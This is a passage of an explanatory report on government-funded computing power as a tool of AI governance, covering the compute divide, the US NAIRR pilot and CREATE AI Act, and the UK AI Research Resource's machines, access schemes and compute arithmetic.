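# Public compute: government-funded computing power as a tool of AI governance

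## What public compute is and why it counts as a governance tool

Public compute is computing power that a government pays for and provides to chosen users, most often university researchers. "Compute" means the chips that train and run AI systems, and the software and data centres that keep them working. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, loosely defines public compute as any scheme that uses government money to give "particular groups" access to computing resources. A government can meet that definition by giving researchers time on a supercomputer it owns, handing out chips, or issuing vouchers for a commercial cloud service. Because the definition depends on who pays, a programme counts even if a private firm owns the machines or users keep their results to themselves.

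Public compute is a narrower term than "public AI", which *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) uses for AI models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. A country can have a lot of public compute without having a public AI model.

Governments were buying big computers for scientists long before deep learning. US defence agencies backed some of the first supercomputers, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories later used theirs for nuclear weapons simulation and climate modelling. Those machines mostly ran physics calculations on general-purpose processors, and agencies often took more than five years to replace them. The older facilities were poorly suited to modern AI, which runs on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) are attempts to provide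 computing power that suits AI.

### From chips to policy

Most of the case for seeing public compute as governance, and more than ordinary science funding, comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Its nineteen authors come from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI. A summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, calls suspicion about the OpenAI connection "healthy" and adds that no author necessarily endorses every claim in the paper.

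The argument for treating public compute as a governance tool is that anyone who can influence where compute goes can influence what gets built. Models improve fairly predictably with more compute, and the amount that developers use to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of about 350 million in thirteen years.

Compute is arguably easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. It is detectable because a leading training cluster holds tens of thousands of specialised chips and draws tens of megawatts, which is hard to hide. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or dataset can be copied indefinitely. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography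 machines that only ASML produces.

From these properties Sastry and colleagues derive three capacities for governments:

- Visibility is the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance by making cloud companies report very large training runs.
- Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom, by changing who has compute.
- Enforcement is the ability to make developers follow rules. The paper's examples include chips that stop working without a valid licence, an idea its authors label highly speculative.

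Public compute is a form of allocation. The paper calls government investment in AI supercomputers and the sharing of government-owned machines, as in NAIRR, "perhaps the paradigmatic examples" of allocation today.

Public compute depends on only part of this argument. An agency that gives away computer time needs excludability to choose its users, and quantifiability to state an award as a number of GPU hours (one chip for one hour). It has little use for detectability or for a bottleneck in Taiwan, because those properties help a government watch or restrain other people's compute. Public compute adds capacity for some projects without restraining anyone.

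That also separates it from two bolder ideas in the same paper. Under a "compute reserve", governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them faster or slower to set the pace of AI as a whole. A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would pool many countries' money in a single international project with its own cluster and possibly its own frontier models.

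### The case for allocation, and the case for cash

Markets allocate compute to those who can pay for it. Sastry and colleagues accept that consumers gain enormously from this, but they are concerned about work whose benefits the producer cannot collect. For example, if a university group found a reliable way to tell when a model is concealing something, every developer and user would benefit, but the group would receive almost none of that value. Economists call this a public good, and markets supply too little of it.

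A government can widen access to data or software by publishing more of it, because extra copies cost almost nothing. Compute is rivalrous, meaning that a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. Opening it to everyone would produce a queue, so someone has to decide who gets to use it. The open market allocates compute to the highest bidder, which is seldom a university or a charity.

To decide what a government should favour, Sastry and colleagues borrow the principle of differential technological development, which Sandbrink and colleagues set out in 2022. The idea is that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do. A government that cannot stop a risky technology can still try to speed up work that makes it safer, defends against it, or provides a less dangerous substitute. For AI, that could mean funding research on controlling models, or cybersecurity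 and biosecurity tools, before the corresponding threats mature.

Another reason for urgency is that better chips and algorithms keep lowering the price of any given capability. If a model that can break into well-defended networks costs \$100 million to train, and that cost halves every year, it will fall below \$1 million after seven years, within reach of far more people than a regulator could monitor. But the capability will be available on large clusters first, and defenders could use those clusters to prepare before it becomes widely affordable. Sastry and colleagues propose directing large, governable clusters towards defence for this reason.

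The argument depends on two questionable assumptions: that defensive work is short of compute, and that defence is separate enough from attack to fund one without the other. A system that finds software flaws for engineers to patch can also find them for attackers to exploit. The proposal is itself conditional on defensive applications being feasible.

They also acknowledge that allocation is "a blunt tool". It depends on knowing in advance which people and projects will do good, and on being able to direct compute to them and away from others. But users do a mixture of useful, harmless and harmful things, and compute is awarded before anyone knows the proportions.

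A footnote in the paper raises another difficulty. Many economists think cash is a better form of help than goods in kind, usually because recipients know best what they lack. A laboratory could spend a \$200,000 grant on renting GPUs, hiring an engineer or buying data, but it could use \$200,000 of GPU time only for computing.

One partial reply is that the economists are thinking of redistribution, which aims to make the recipient better off, while allocation aims to change which research gets done. But a funder can tie a cash grant to a research topic just as easily. Scale is the better reply. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* that hardware is much cheaper to buy and maintain through national infrastructure than through scattered groups. Money also does not always secure chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, even firms with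 budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for large orders.

The cash objection is strongest if compute is not what researchers lack. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, surveyed more than four hundred AI researchers for a 2023 report. More of them named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as what they would spend extra money on, and as a limit on what they chose to work on. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers. *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 conference paper with more than five hundred survey responses, reports the same pattern, with talent and data ahead of compute.

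These surveys are the best evidence against making public compute a priority, and they fit a caveat in Sastry and colleagues that extra compute is wasted without people who can use it. But the surveys can miss unmet need, because researchers tend to choose questions that their equipment can answer. Someone who gave up on training large models years ago and now studies something that needs less compute may truthfully say that compute is not holding back their current project.

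### How wide the compute divide is

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) introduced the phrase "compute divide" for the gap between large firms and less privileged universities. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated 2012 as a natural experiment. That year a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and methods that need a lot of computing power became dominant in AI but had little effect on other parts of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed used the conferences outside AI to construct a "synthetic control", an estimate of how participation in AI conferences would have developed without this change.

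Against that baseline, technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The design provides good evidence that something changed in 2012 but weaker evidence that compute was the cause, because compute was inferred from the vocabulary of the papers, and the big firms also had better data and higher salaries.

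Besiroglu and colleagues came closer to measuring compute itself. From a set of 650 notable models, they identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built around 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The researchers also recorded the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with industry authors reported equipment five times as powerful as other teams', and some 30% of industry teams had more powerful equipment than the best-equipped academics.

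Those figures are now out of date. For more recent conditions, Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, still rely on a 2024 survey in which the typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *$100K or 100 Days* that, with well-chosen settings, four GPUs could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. But much larger models already existed in 2020, when GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

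Newer measurements come from published papers, which show what computing power researchers used but not what they could have used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and surveyed 229 first authors. The median was again four GPUs, and the number of GPUs was not strongly linked to whether the senior author worked at a university or a company. But industry dominated the top of the range in operations per second. Where survey answers could be compared with the papers, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than their paper stated, which suggests that papers understate the hardware used.

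*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers on language processing through 2025, by both academic and industry authors. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many GPUs they used, 35.9% used one or two and only 11.7% used nine or more. The median set-up had a theoretical peak of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four of Nvidia's A100 chips, which launched in 2020. Papers with industry authors again reported more compute.

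The typical academic paper and the typical industry paper may use similar amounts of compute. The gap is in the largest experiments, which need dozens or thousands of chips, and public compute can add the most there.

It is less clear whether more compute leads to better science. Chen and colleagues found that, from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of each year's papers accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported computing capability but only 27% to 32% of citations. Ten times the hardware was associated with a citation rank about 3.5 percentile points higher. These results weaken the case that more GPUs will make a field flourish. They are less relevant to allocating compute for safety, because citations are a poor measure of public goods and the data exclude experiments that nobody could afford.

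The private sector's lead in computing power limits what any public programme can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the private sector's share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by 2.7, so the ratio between them grew by half each year. It also estimates that OpenAI alone had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025. OpenAI serves about a billion users, so comparing it with one professor isn't fair, but no national research programme is going to close a gap of that size. Such a programme might let outsiders run some experiments that would otherwise happen only inside firms, or not at all.

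Use of public machines is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the top tier of US research universities accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time on the shared national systems.

### Four ways to provide it

Davies and Vipra interviewed more than twenty policymakers and experts and sorted existing programmes into four families.

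General-purpose supercomputers are the oldest form of public compute. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) splits the cost evenly between the EU and its member states. It reserves half of the capacity for researchers based in the EU, and member states control the rest. These machines can serve both weather forecasters and AI researchers, but the effects of a poor hardware choice last for years. Britain's ARCHER2 has no GPUs, which some people now consider a mistake.

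AI-focused machines, such as Isambard-AI in the UK's AIRR, consist mainly of GPUs and come with software and support for AI work. They suit safety research better than the older type. But their planners have few reliable forecasts of demand, so they must rely largely on judgement when deciding what to buy.

Decentralised networks link many smaller sites. Chinese cities, for example, own data centres that operate within a national framework, and they can share equipment through platforms. Davies and Vipra doubt that anyone has yet shown that such networks work at national scale with very large investments. Connecting different kinds of chips is also hard.

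In market-based provision, private companies own the machines and the government subsidises the users. Under the IndiaAI Mission, for example, approved researchers, non-profits and government bodies choose the chips or cloud service they need and apply for a subsidy.

The main practical choice is between credits for commercial cloud services and machines that the state owns. Credits are quicker. As Sastry and colleagues point out, they require no new institution and draw on cloud companies' existing expertise. They also suit many users: Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need small clusters for development work, not a giant machine. But the money strengthens the biggest cloud providers, which are already very strong. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up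 from 63% in early 2024. For countries other than the United States and China, credits may also deepen dependence on foreign firms.

Owning a cluster costs a government more than handing out credits and takes longer, and the government depends on chip makers either way. But ownership gives it more control. Allocation is possible only because compute is excludable, and whoever holds the hardware decides whom to exclude. A government with its own cluster can reserve part of it for safety research, change the priorities next year, or turn a user away. If it hands out credits instead, it decides who gets the money but depends on the provider's prices, spare capacity and terms of service for the rest.

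## The US National AI Research Resource

NAIRR combines time on federally funded computers with credits donated by companies. It began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that funds much of America's university research, to set up a task force with the White House science office. The task force had to study whether a shared national facility for AI research was feasible and how the government should run one. Its twelve expert members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. After eighteen months, the task force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) concluded that the facility was feasible and described a programme far larger than the one that exists today.

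### The plan of January 2023

The Task Force gave NAIRR four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. The plan lists AI safety, auditing and bias mitigation among several fields that could benefit from wider access to computing. But its proposed rules for allocating compute favour academic researchers, especially those in underserved communities, rather than any particular research topic.

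NSF would house the programme, and a committee of senior officials from several agencies would set its direction. An "Operating Entity" outside government would run it day to day. Universities, national laboratories and companies, rather than the Operating Entity, would provide the main computers, mostly under contracts with the agencies.

The Task Force put the cost at about \$2.6 billion over six years. Of this, \$2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, in investments of \$750 million every two years. Equipment would stay in service for six years, so the government would eventually replace about a third of it every two years. The Operating Entity would get \$55–65 million a year, and an outside evaluator \$5 million.

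The initial target was 48 to 60 million hours a year on machines with four GPUs each, enough to give 50,000 researchers and students 1,000 hours apiece. The same capacity could instead give 25,000 people 1,000 hours each and support up to 40 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3. Capacity would triple by about the end of the second year. The Task Force also wanted at least one supercomputer that could train a trillion-parameter model.

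The estimate of demand behind these figures was rough. The Task Force took one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021 and adjusted it for "known oversubscription of about 125 percent", which could mean that requests were either 1.25 or 2.25 times supply. It concluded that the agency should have spent more than \$1 billion on some 19,000 users, or about \$53 million per thousand, and then allowed for growth. It also assumed that AI researchers would need about as much computing as other supercomputer users. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the plan's own figures for language models, which put the cost of training at \$50,000 for a model with 110 million parameters and \$1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion.

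### Who would get the compute

Agencies would hand out some of the compute themselves, as credits they could attach to their research grants. Each agency would have a cap, which might depend on how much AI research it supports and what it contributes to NAIRR.

Other researchers would apply to the Operating Entity for peer review, and larger requests would get closer review. A "startup" request, worth about \$1,000 of computing time to get a project going, would need only a simple form, and staff would answer within two weeks. For a larger award, researchers would submit a proposal that described their funding and estimated their computing needs. Expert panels would meet every quarter and could accept, cut or reject the request, or send the applicant to a different machine. Users might be able to buy computing time beyond their award. The Operating Entity's leaders could also give out 5–10%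 of the resources at their discretion, for instance in a pandemic.

This is a sensible way to protect an expensive resource, but it sorts projects by cost, which is a poor guide to whether they will help or harm anyone. Allocation is such a blunt tool because it depends on judging that. To help with this judgement, the Task Force proposed an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight people, who would help the Operating Entity write criteria for research proposals. The criteria would cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so they might do little to catch a project that made cyberattacks easier.

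All users would complete training every year. A public register would show each project's team, data, methods and expected results, and users would share their code and papers where possible. NAIRR would have an open zone for ordinary research and teaching, and a secure zone for sensitive material such as health records and confidential government data.

### A pilot on borrowed machines

The Task Force planned for Congress to authorise and fund NAIRR first. Instead, the pilot came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The pilot opened in January 2024 for a planned two years, with an early emphasis on safe and trustworthy AI. It relied heavily on supercomputers that agencies already had and on gifts from companies.

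NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, while NASA and the National Institutes of Health offered datasets. Nvidia pledged \$30 million in support, including \$24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft pledged \$20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI offered up to \$1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to its Claude model for work related to climate change.

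The private pledges with a stated dollar value total about \$57 million, whereas the Task Force wanted \$750 million for resources every two years. This comparison leaves out the federal machines, which NSF lists without a dollar value, and some large private gifts, such as one partner's million GPU hours. It also relies on the companies' own valuations of their products.

Donors have some influence over who gets their compute. Anthropic limited its offer to a single subject, and the chip maker Cerebras offered its experts' help in selecting projects. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for an organisation to run the programme, describes partners' technical staff as "directly involved in the allocation and utilization" of what they contribute. Donations save the government money, but they also let companies with commercial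 interests in AI help choose the projects.

Researchers, educators and students in the United States apply through an online portal. The requirements depend partly on the machine. For Summit, researchers had to propose work that would need at least a fifth of the system. The pilot also makes small awards. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a startup allocation to a group at Cornell University for KnotGym, a virtual environment that tests whether AI models can tie and untie knots. As the Task Force had recommended, the pilot publishes a list of its projects, with the machines and hours each one received.

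Official totals for the pilot differ, mainly because they cover different dates and count different things. NSF counted over 400 research teams and educators in the first 18 months, to mid-2025. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, gives about 900 teams and educators for the first two and a half years. Counts of research projects alone are lower. NSF reported more than 600 projects around the second anniversary, along with 6,000 students, and over 800 projects in September 2026. On either measure, the pilot grew quickly in its third year.

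These figures measure how many people NAIRR served, but not what they would have done without it. The Task Force wanted an independent evaluator to make that comparison. NSF's two-year account gives five examples of projects, including a model that identifies farm pests, another that supports radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a study of how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. According to NSF, many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without NAIRR. That is plausible given that a typical academic has four GPUs, but five projects chosen by the funder are weak evidence for a programme with hundreds. The totals also omit rejected applications, so they don't show how far demand exceeds supply.

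### How much computing the pilot had

In 2024 CSET added up the hardware at the six computing centres that initially supplied the pilot. Together the machines could perform 3.77 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), roughly as many as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By some estimates, Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000 H100s by then.

CSET then worked out how long the pilot's machines would take to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to outside estimates. Dividing this by the pilot's 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s gives 5.6 million seconds, or about 64 days.

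The 64-day estimate assumes every chip runs at its top speed throughout. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 40% of the theoretical maximum is more realistic for a large training run. At that rate, the run would take 64 ÷ 0.4 = 160 days.

Summit also accounted for 87.5% of the total, and its operators planned to retire it in October 2024. The remaining machines were equivalent to only about 600 H100s. The table's full-use figures for all the machines and for Summit come from CSET, and the other figures are calculated from them.

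| Hardware | Days to train GPT-4 at full use | Days at 40% use |
|---|---|---|
| All the pilot's initial machines | 64 | 160 |
| Summit alone | 73 | 183 |
| All machines except Summit | 512 | 1,280 |

Even these figures overstate the computing power the pilot gave AI projects, because scientists in other fields were using the same machines. CSET estimated what AI projects received by multiplying the hours in each award by the speed of the hardware. The awards came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15% of the computation used to train GPT-4. At full speed, all the machines together could have done that much work in ten days.

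CSET counted about 3.3 million hours of awards, some in GPU hours and some in hours on machines with several processors. It left 750,000 of those hours out of the FLOP total because they weren't tied to a specific system. The Task Force's initial target was at least 48 million hours a year. The units don't match exactly, but the pilot clearly began at a small fraction of the planned size.

The calculation is more useful as a guide to what was possible, since no university was going to train GPT-4 on the pilot and no single project could have used all the machines. Apart from Summit, the machines suited smaller models and experiments that need far less computing power than training a leading system.

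CSET's estimate describes the pilot's first months and is now out of date. In 2026, NSF's list of partners still included Summit but no successor to it. Researchers do have other machines. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project for studying the internal workings of large language models, uses DeltaAI, a cluster in Illinois.

### An operations center without its own supercomputer

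The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it going. On 1 September 2026 the agency announced a NAIRR Operations Center to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, build a single portal, train users and gradually take over work from the pilot's teams.

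NSF has awarded the Operations Center \$35 million over five years, an average of \$7 million a year. The Task Force wanted \$55–65 million a year for the equivalent body, including \$10 million for the portal and connecting the resources.

Part of the difference comes from the Operations Center's narrower job. NSF separately pays other teams to run parts of the pilot, at least for now. It has also ruled out using the award to buy or operate the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions for new ones. A good portal could help more people use the existing compute, but NAIRR will still depend on agencies' other budgets and on donations to add more compute. NSF will review the Operations Center after two years and could later renew the award for another five.

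NAIRR's goals have also changed since 2023. NSF now wants it to accelerate discovery, expand the AI workforce, increase the capacity and use of AI resources, and "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". The last goal is worded more specifically than "trustworthy AI" and is closer to the work of safety researchers. A goal about the size and training of the workforce has replaced the goal of more diverse talent. This fits a wider change at NSF, which in April 2025 began terminating grants that Trump administration officials considered too focused on diversity.

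The new programme emphasises using AI for science. Ashley Atkins, the Operations Center's deputy director, told Bruch that its work is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. A programme with that emphasis can be valuable and still do little to influence how AI itself develops.

### The CREATE AI Act

NSF built the pilot and the Operations Center without a law making NAIRR a permanent programme, so a later administration could close NAIRR more easily. The CREATE AI Act would establish it permanently in law. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but that version was not enacted.

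There are now two bills to establish NAIRR. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), S. 4441, would require NSF to do so within a year of the law taking effect. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would require NSF's director to judge the pilot a success first.

Both bills would open NAIRR to researchers, educators and students in the United States who belong to a university, a non-profit, a federal agency or a small business with federal funding. Large AI companies would not qualify unless NSF and the White House science office added them. The Senate text also excludes people who work for certain foreign governments. NSF could charge fees on a published scale, but it would have to offer a free tier.

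The size of that free tier would depend on the money available, and neither bill authorises a sum. A separate bill that the House committee approved on the same day would authorise \$20 million a year for the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and security. An authorisation does not guarantee money, because Congress appropriates funds separately, but it gives later budgets a target. Without one, the CREATE AI Act could make NAIRR permanent but leave it small. Senator Martin Heinrich's office reports in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access* that he put \$30 million for NAIRR into a spending bill for fiscal year 2025, compared with the Task Force's budget of about \$440 million a year.

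The sponsors present the act partly as a safety measure. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House bill, said it would give researchers what they need "to develop safe and trustworthy AI" (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Heinrich's office lists safe, reliable and trustworthy AI among NAIRR's primary goals, along with support for testing and evaluating AI systems.

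Neither bill lists either goal among its purposes. The Senate bill's purposes are to advance research on or with AI and to develop the workforce's AI skills, and the House bill adds research capacity. The House bill mentions safety only in provisions on training new users and reviewing NAIRR's resources. NSF could still favour safety research under either bill, and its current goals give it a reason to. But a future director could legally drop that priority, and safety researchers who lost access would have no statutory purpose to cite.

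The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee when its sponsors introduced it on 29 April 2026. The House committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to none on 25 June, and in early September LegiScan's *US HB2385* still showed that vote as the bill's last action. Late that month, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs.

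Obernolte is also drafting a broader AI bill with Representative Lori Trahan that would put NAIRR into law. The bill could give NAIRR another route through Congress, but it would also override many state AI laws. That is far more contentious than NAIRR, which nobody on the committee voted against. If the CREATE AI Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

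## The UK AI Research Resource

The UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a small group of AI supercomputers that the British government funds and that researchers, public bodies and smaller firms can use for free. Britain bought AIRR's main machines for this purpose, whereas NAIRR relies on machines lent by agencies and companies. Ownership gives ministers more control over who gets the compute, and they have exercised that control since 2025.

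### A stop-start beginning

In March 2023 the government's Future of Compute review recommended immediately starting work on an exascale supercomputer, one that can do 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Later that year the government committed £300 million to the first phase of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), with one machine in Bristol and another in Cambridge.

The government that took office in 2024 kept those two machines but dropped much of the remaining plan. Ministers cancelled the exascale machine because of "short-term affordability challenges", according to *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. They also shelved £500 million that the previous government had promised for expanding AIRR.

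In January 2025 the same government changed course and pledged to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published that July by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the funding. AIRR would get over £1 billion and grow from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420. A separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, for simulation as well as AI, would get up to £750 million. DSIT's AIRR work has since passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

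An AI exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second on low-precision numbers, which AI chips process several times faster and many AI calculations can tolerate. The Bristol machine's 21 AI exaFLOPS works out to about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each of its 5,448 GPUs. Nvidia's chips reach that speed only with 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. For ordinary training, about 10¹⁵ per chip is more realistic. At that speed, the Bristol machine has about as much computing power as all the NAIRR pilot's initial machines together.

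Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year, no faster than public clusters were already growing. If private clusters keep growing faster, AIRR could meet its target and still fall further behind industry. The target is equivalent to about 109,000 of today's Bristol GPUs, or 6% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025.

### The machines

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. Each of its Nvidia "superchips" combines a general-purpose processor with an H100-generation GPU. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel GPUs. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Narayan (2026) confirmed that neither machine had gained any chips between July 2025 and April 2026.

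The first expansion came in June 2026, when Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million machine with AMD chips. Hazell (2026), a manager at the Bristol supercomputing centre, writes in *UK Sovereign AI* that it has about six times Dawn's performance. The government's *AI Research Resource* page lists Isambard-AI and Zenith but no longer mentions Dawn.

Most of the promised growth depends on a machine that does not yet have a home. In June 2026 the government announced a £750 million "heterogeneous" supercomputer, which will combine established chips with newer designs. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for organisations willing to host it, divides the budget into three parts:

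- £150 million for novel chips that specialise in inference, the running of finished models. DSIT promises to buy them in advance so that their makers have a guaranteed customer.
- £250 million for more specialised hardware.
- £350 million for chips from established makers, the data centre and related infrastructure.

The first part should open in early 2028 and use up to 10 megawatts of power. The full system, at 20–30 megawatts, should follow in the financial year 2029–30. Prospective hosts had until 10 August 2026 to come forward, and the Secretary of State will make the final choice. The host will run the site, but the department will keep control of the access policy.

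The mixture of chips is partly industrial policy. Emran Mian, DSIT's top official, told the Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* hearing (2026) that the department would once have bought whatever chips seemed fastest, probably from one or two American companies. It now wants to leave room for British designs, so that young chip firms can win their first large customer.

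The National Audit Office found that Britain's current general-purpose supercomputer, ARCHER2, opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than planners expected. A system that joins several unfamiliar kinds of chip could be delayed for the same reason, which would keep researchers waiting. Its full launch date leaves little spare time before the 2030 target.

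### A ladder of access routes

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, runs most of the schemes that grant access to AIRR. Awards range from small trial allocations to enough compute to train a large model. The official guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes the schemes for smaller awards, and separate calls for applications cover the rest.

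| Route | Largest and smallest awards | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU hours over 3 months | Researchers in UK universities, firms and other organisations |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU hours over 3 months | Small and medium-sized UK firms |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000–150,000 GPU hours over 6 months | UK research bodies, charities and firms of any size |
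| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | 200,000–1 million GPU hours over 6 months | UK research bodies, charities and firms in priority fields |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000–1.4 million GPU hours over 6 or 12 months | UK researchers and AI developers in priority fields |
| Sovereign AI (first round closed) | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Start-ups doing AI research in the UK |
| Cloud call (closed July 2026) | Up to £400,000 in cloud credits | Small and medium-sized UK firms |

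Gateway is for newcomers and people who want to test their code before requesting more compute. Rapid Access supports firms developing an AI product that they have not yet launched.

For Innovator awards, UKRI (2025) asked reviewers to consider a project's potential to advance AI research, its contribution to the country's AI capacity, its ethics and whether it needed the hours requested. UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. Anyone who had not would spend the first month proving that the work could run at scale before receiving the rest of the hours.

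The *AI open access call* (2026) also required previous experience with GPUs and evidence that further progress needed more compute. The other criteria were fit with a priority field, credible results, ambition and ethics. These tests help keep compute from going to people who cannot use it, but they favour groups that already have some equipment. A researcher who has avoided large experiments for lack of GPUs must start at the lowest level of access.

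The open call used "distributed peer review" to choose between projects. Each applicant had to assess up to five rival proposals, and missing the deadline meant automatic rejection. UKRI put reviewers in separate pools from the projects they scored, so that marking down a rival could not help their own bid. It then sorted proposals into three tiers and funded the top one first, with a partial lottery where there was not enough compute for every project. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose among good projects that reviewers cannot reliably rank, but it makes the final selection weaker evidence of which projects the government considers most useful.

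The call had a budget of 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran constantly. That was enough for five of the largest awards or 160 of the smallest. The government can pause users' access when the machine is needed for a higher-priority project or a national emergency.

None of these awards includes cash, so a university that wins a million GPU hours must fund salaries from other sources. Subsidy law also requires firms to pay part of a project's cost. In the Innovator and open calls, compute could make up at most 70% of a small firm's costs for a feasibility study, so a firm receiving £70,000 worth of free compute would have to contribute at least £30,000 of its own. For work closer to a finished product, the limit was 45%.

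### What the largest award can do

An award of 1.4 million GPU hours is enough to run about 160 GPUs day and night for a year (1,400,000 ÷ 8,760 hours).

Suppose each GPU can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run achieves 40% of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is:

160 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is roughly a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4. On the same assumptions, the whole of Isambard-AI would need about 110 days to match the computation used to train GPT-4. A Gateway award yields about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the GPT-4 estimate.

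Even the largest AIRR award cannot give a university as much computing power as a leading AI company has. But it provides 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about six times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and far more than an academic could get from four GPUs.

The same arithmetic can help check reported results. Prima Mente, a start-up that studies dementia, received a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) describes the company's latest model as having 100 billion parameters and training on 80 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which developers divide data. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this model would need 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than thirty times what the award could supply. The model may use only some of its parameters for each token, or 80 trillion may be the size of the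 available dataset. In any case, the reported figures cannot be used to judge what a million GPU hours can train.

### Ministers' priorities

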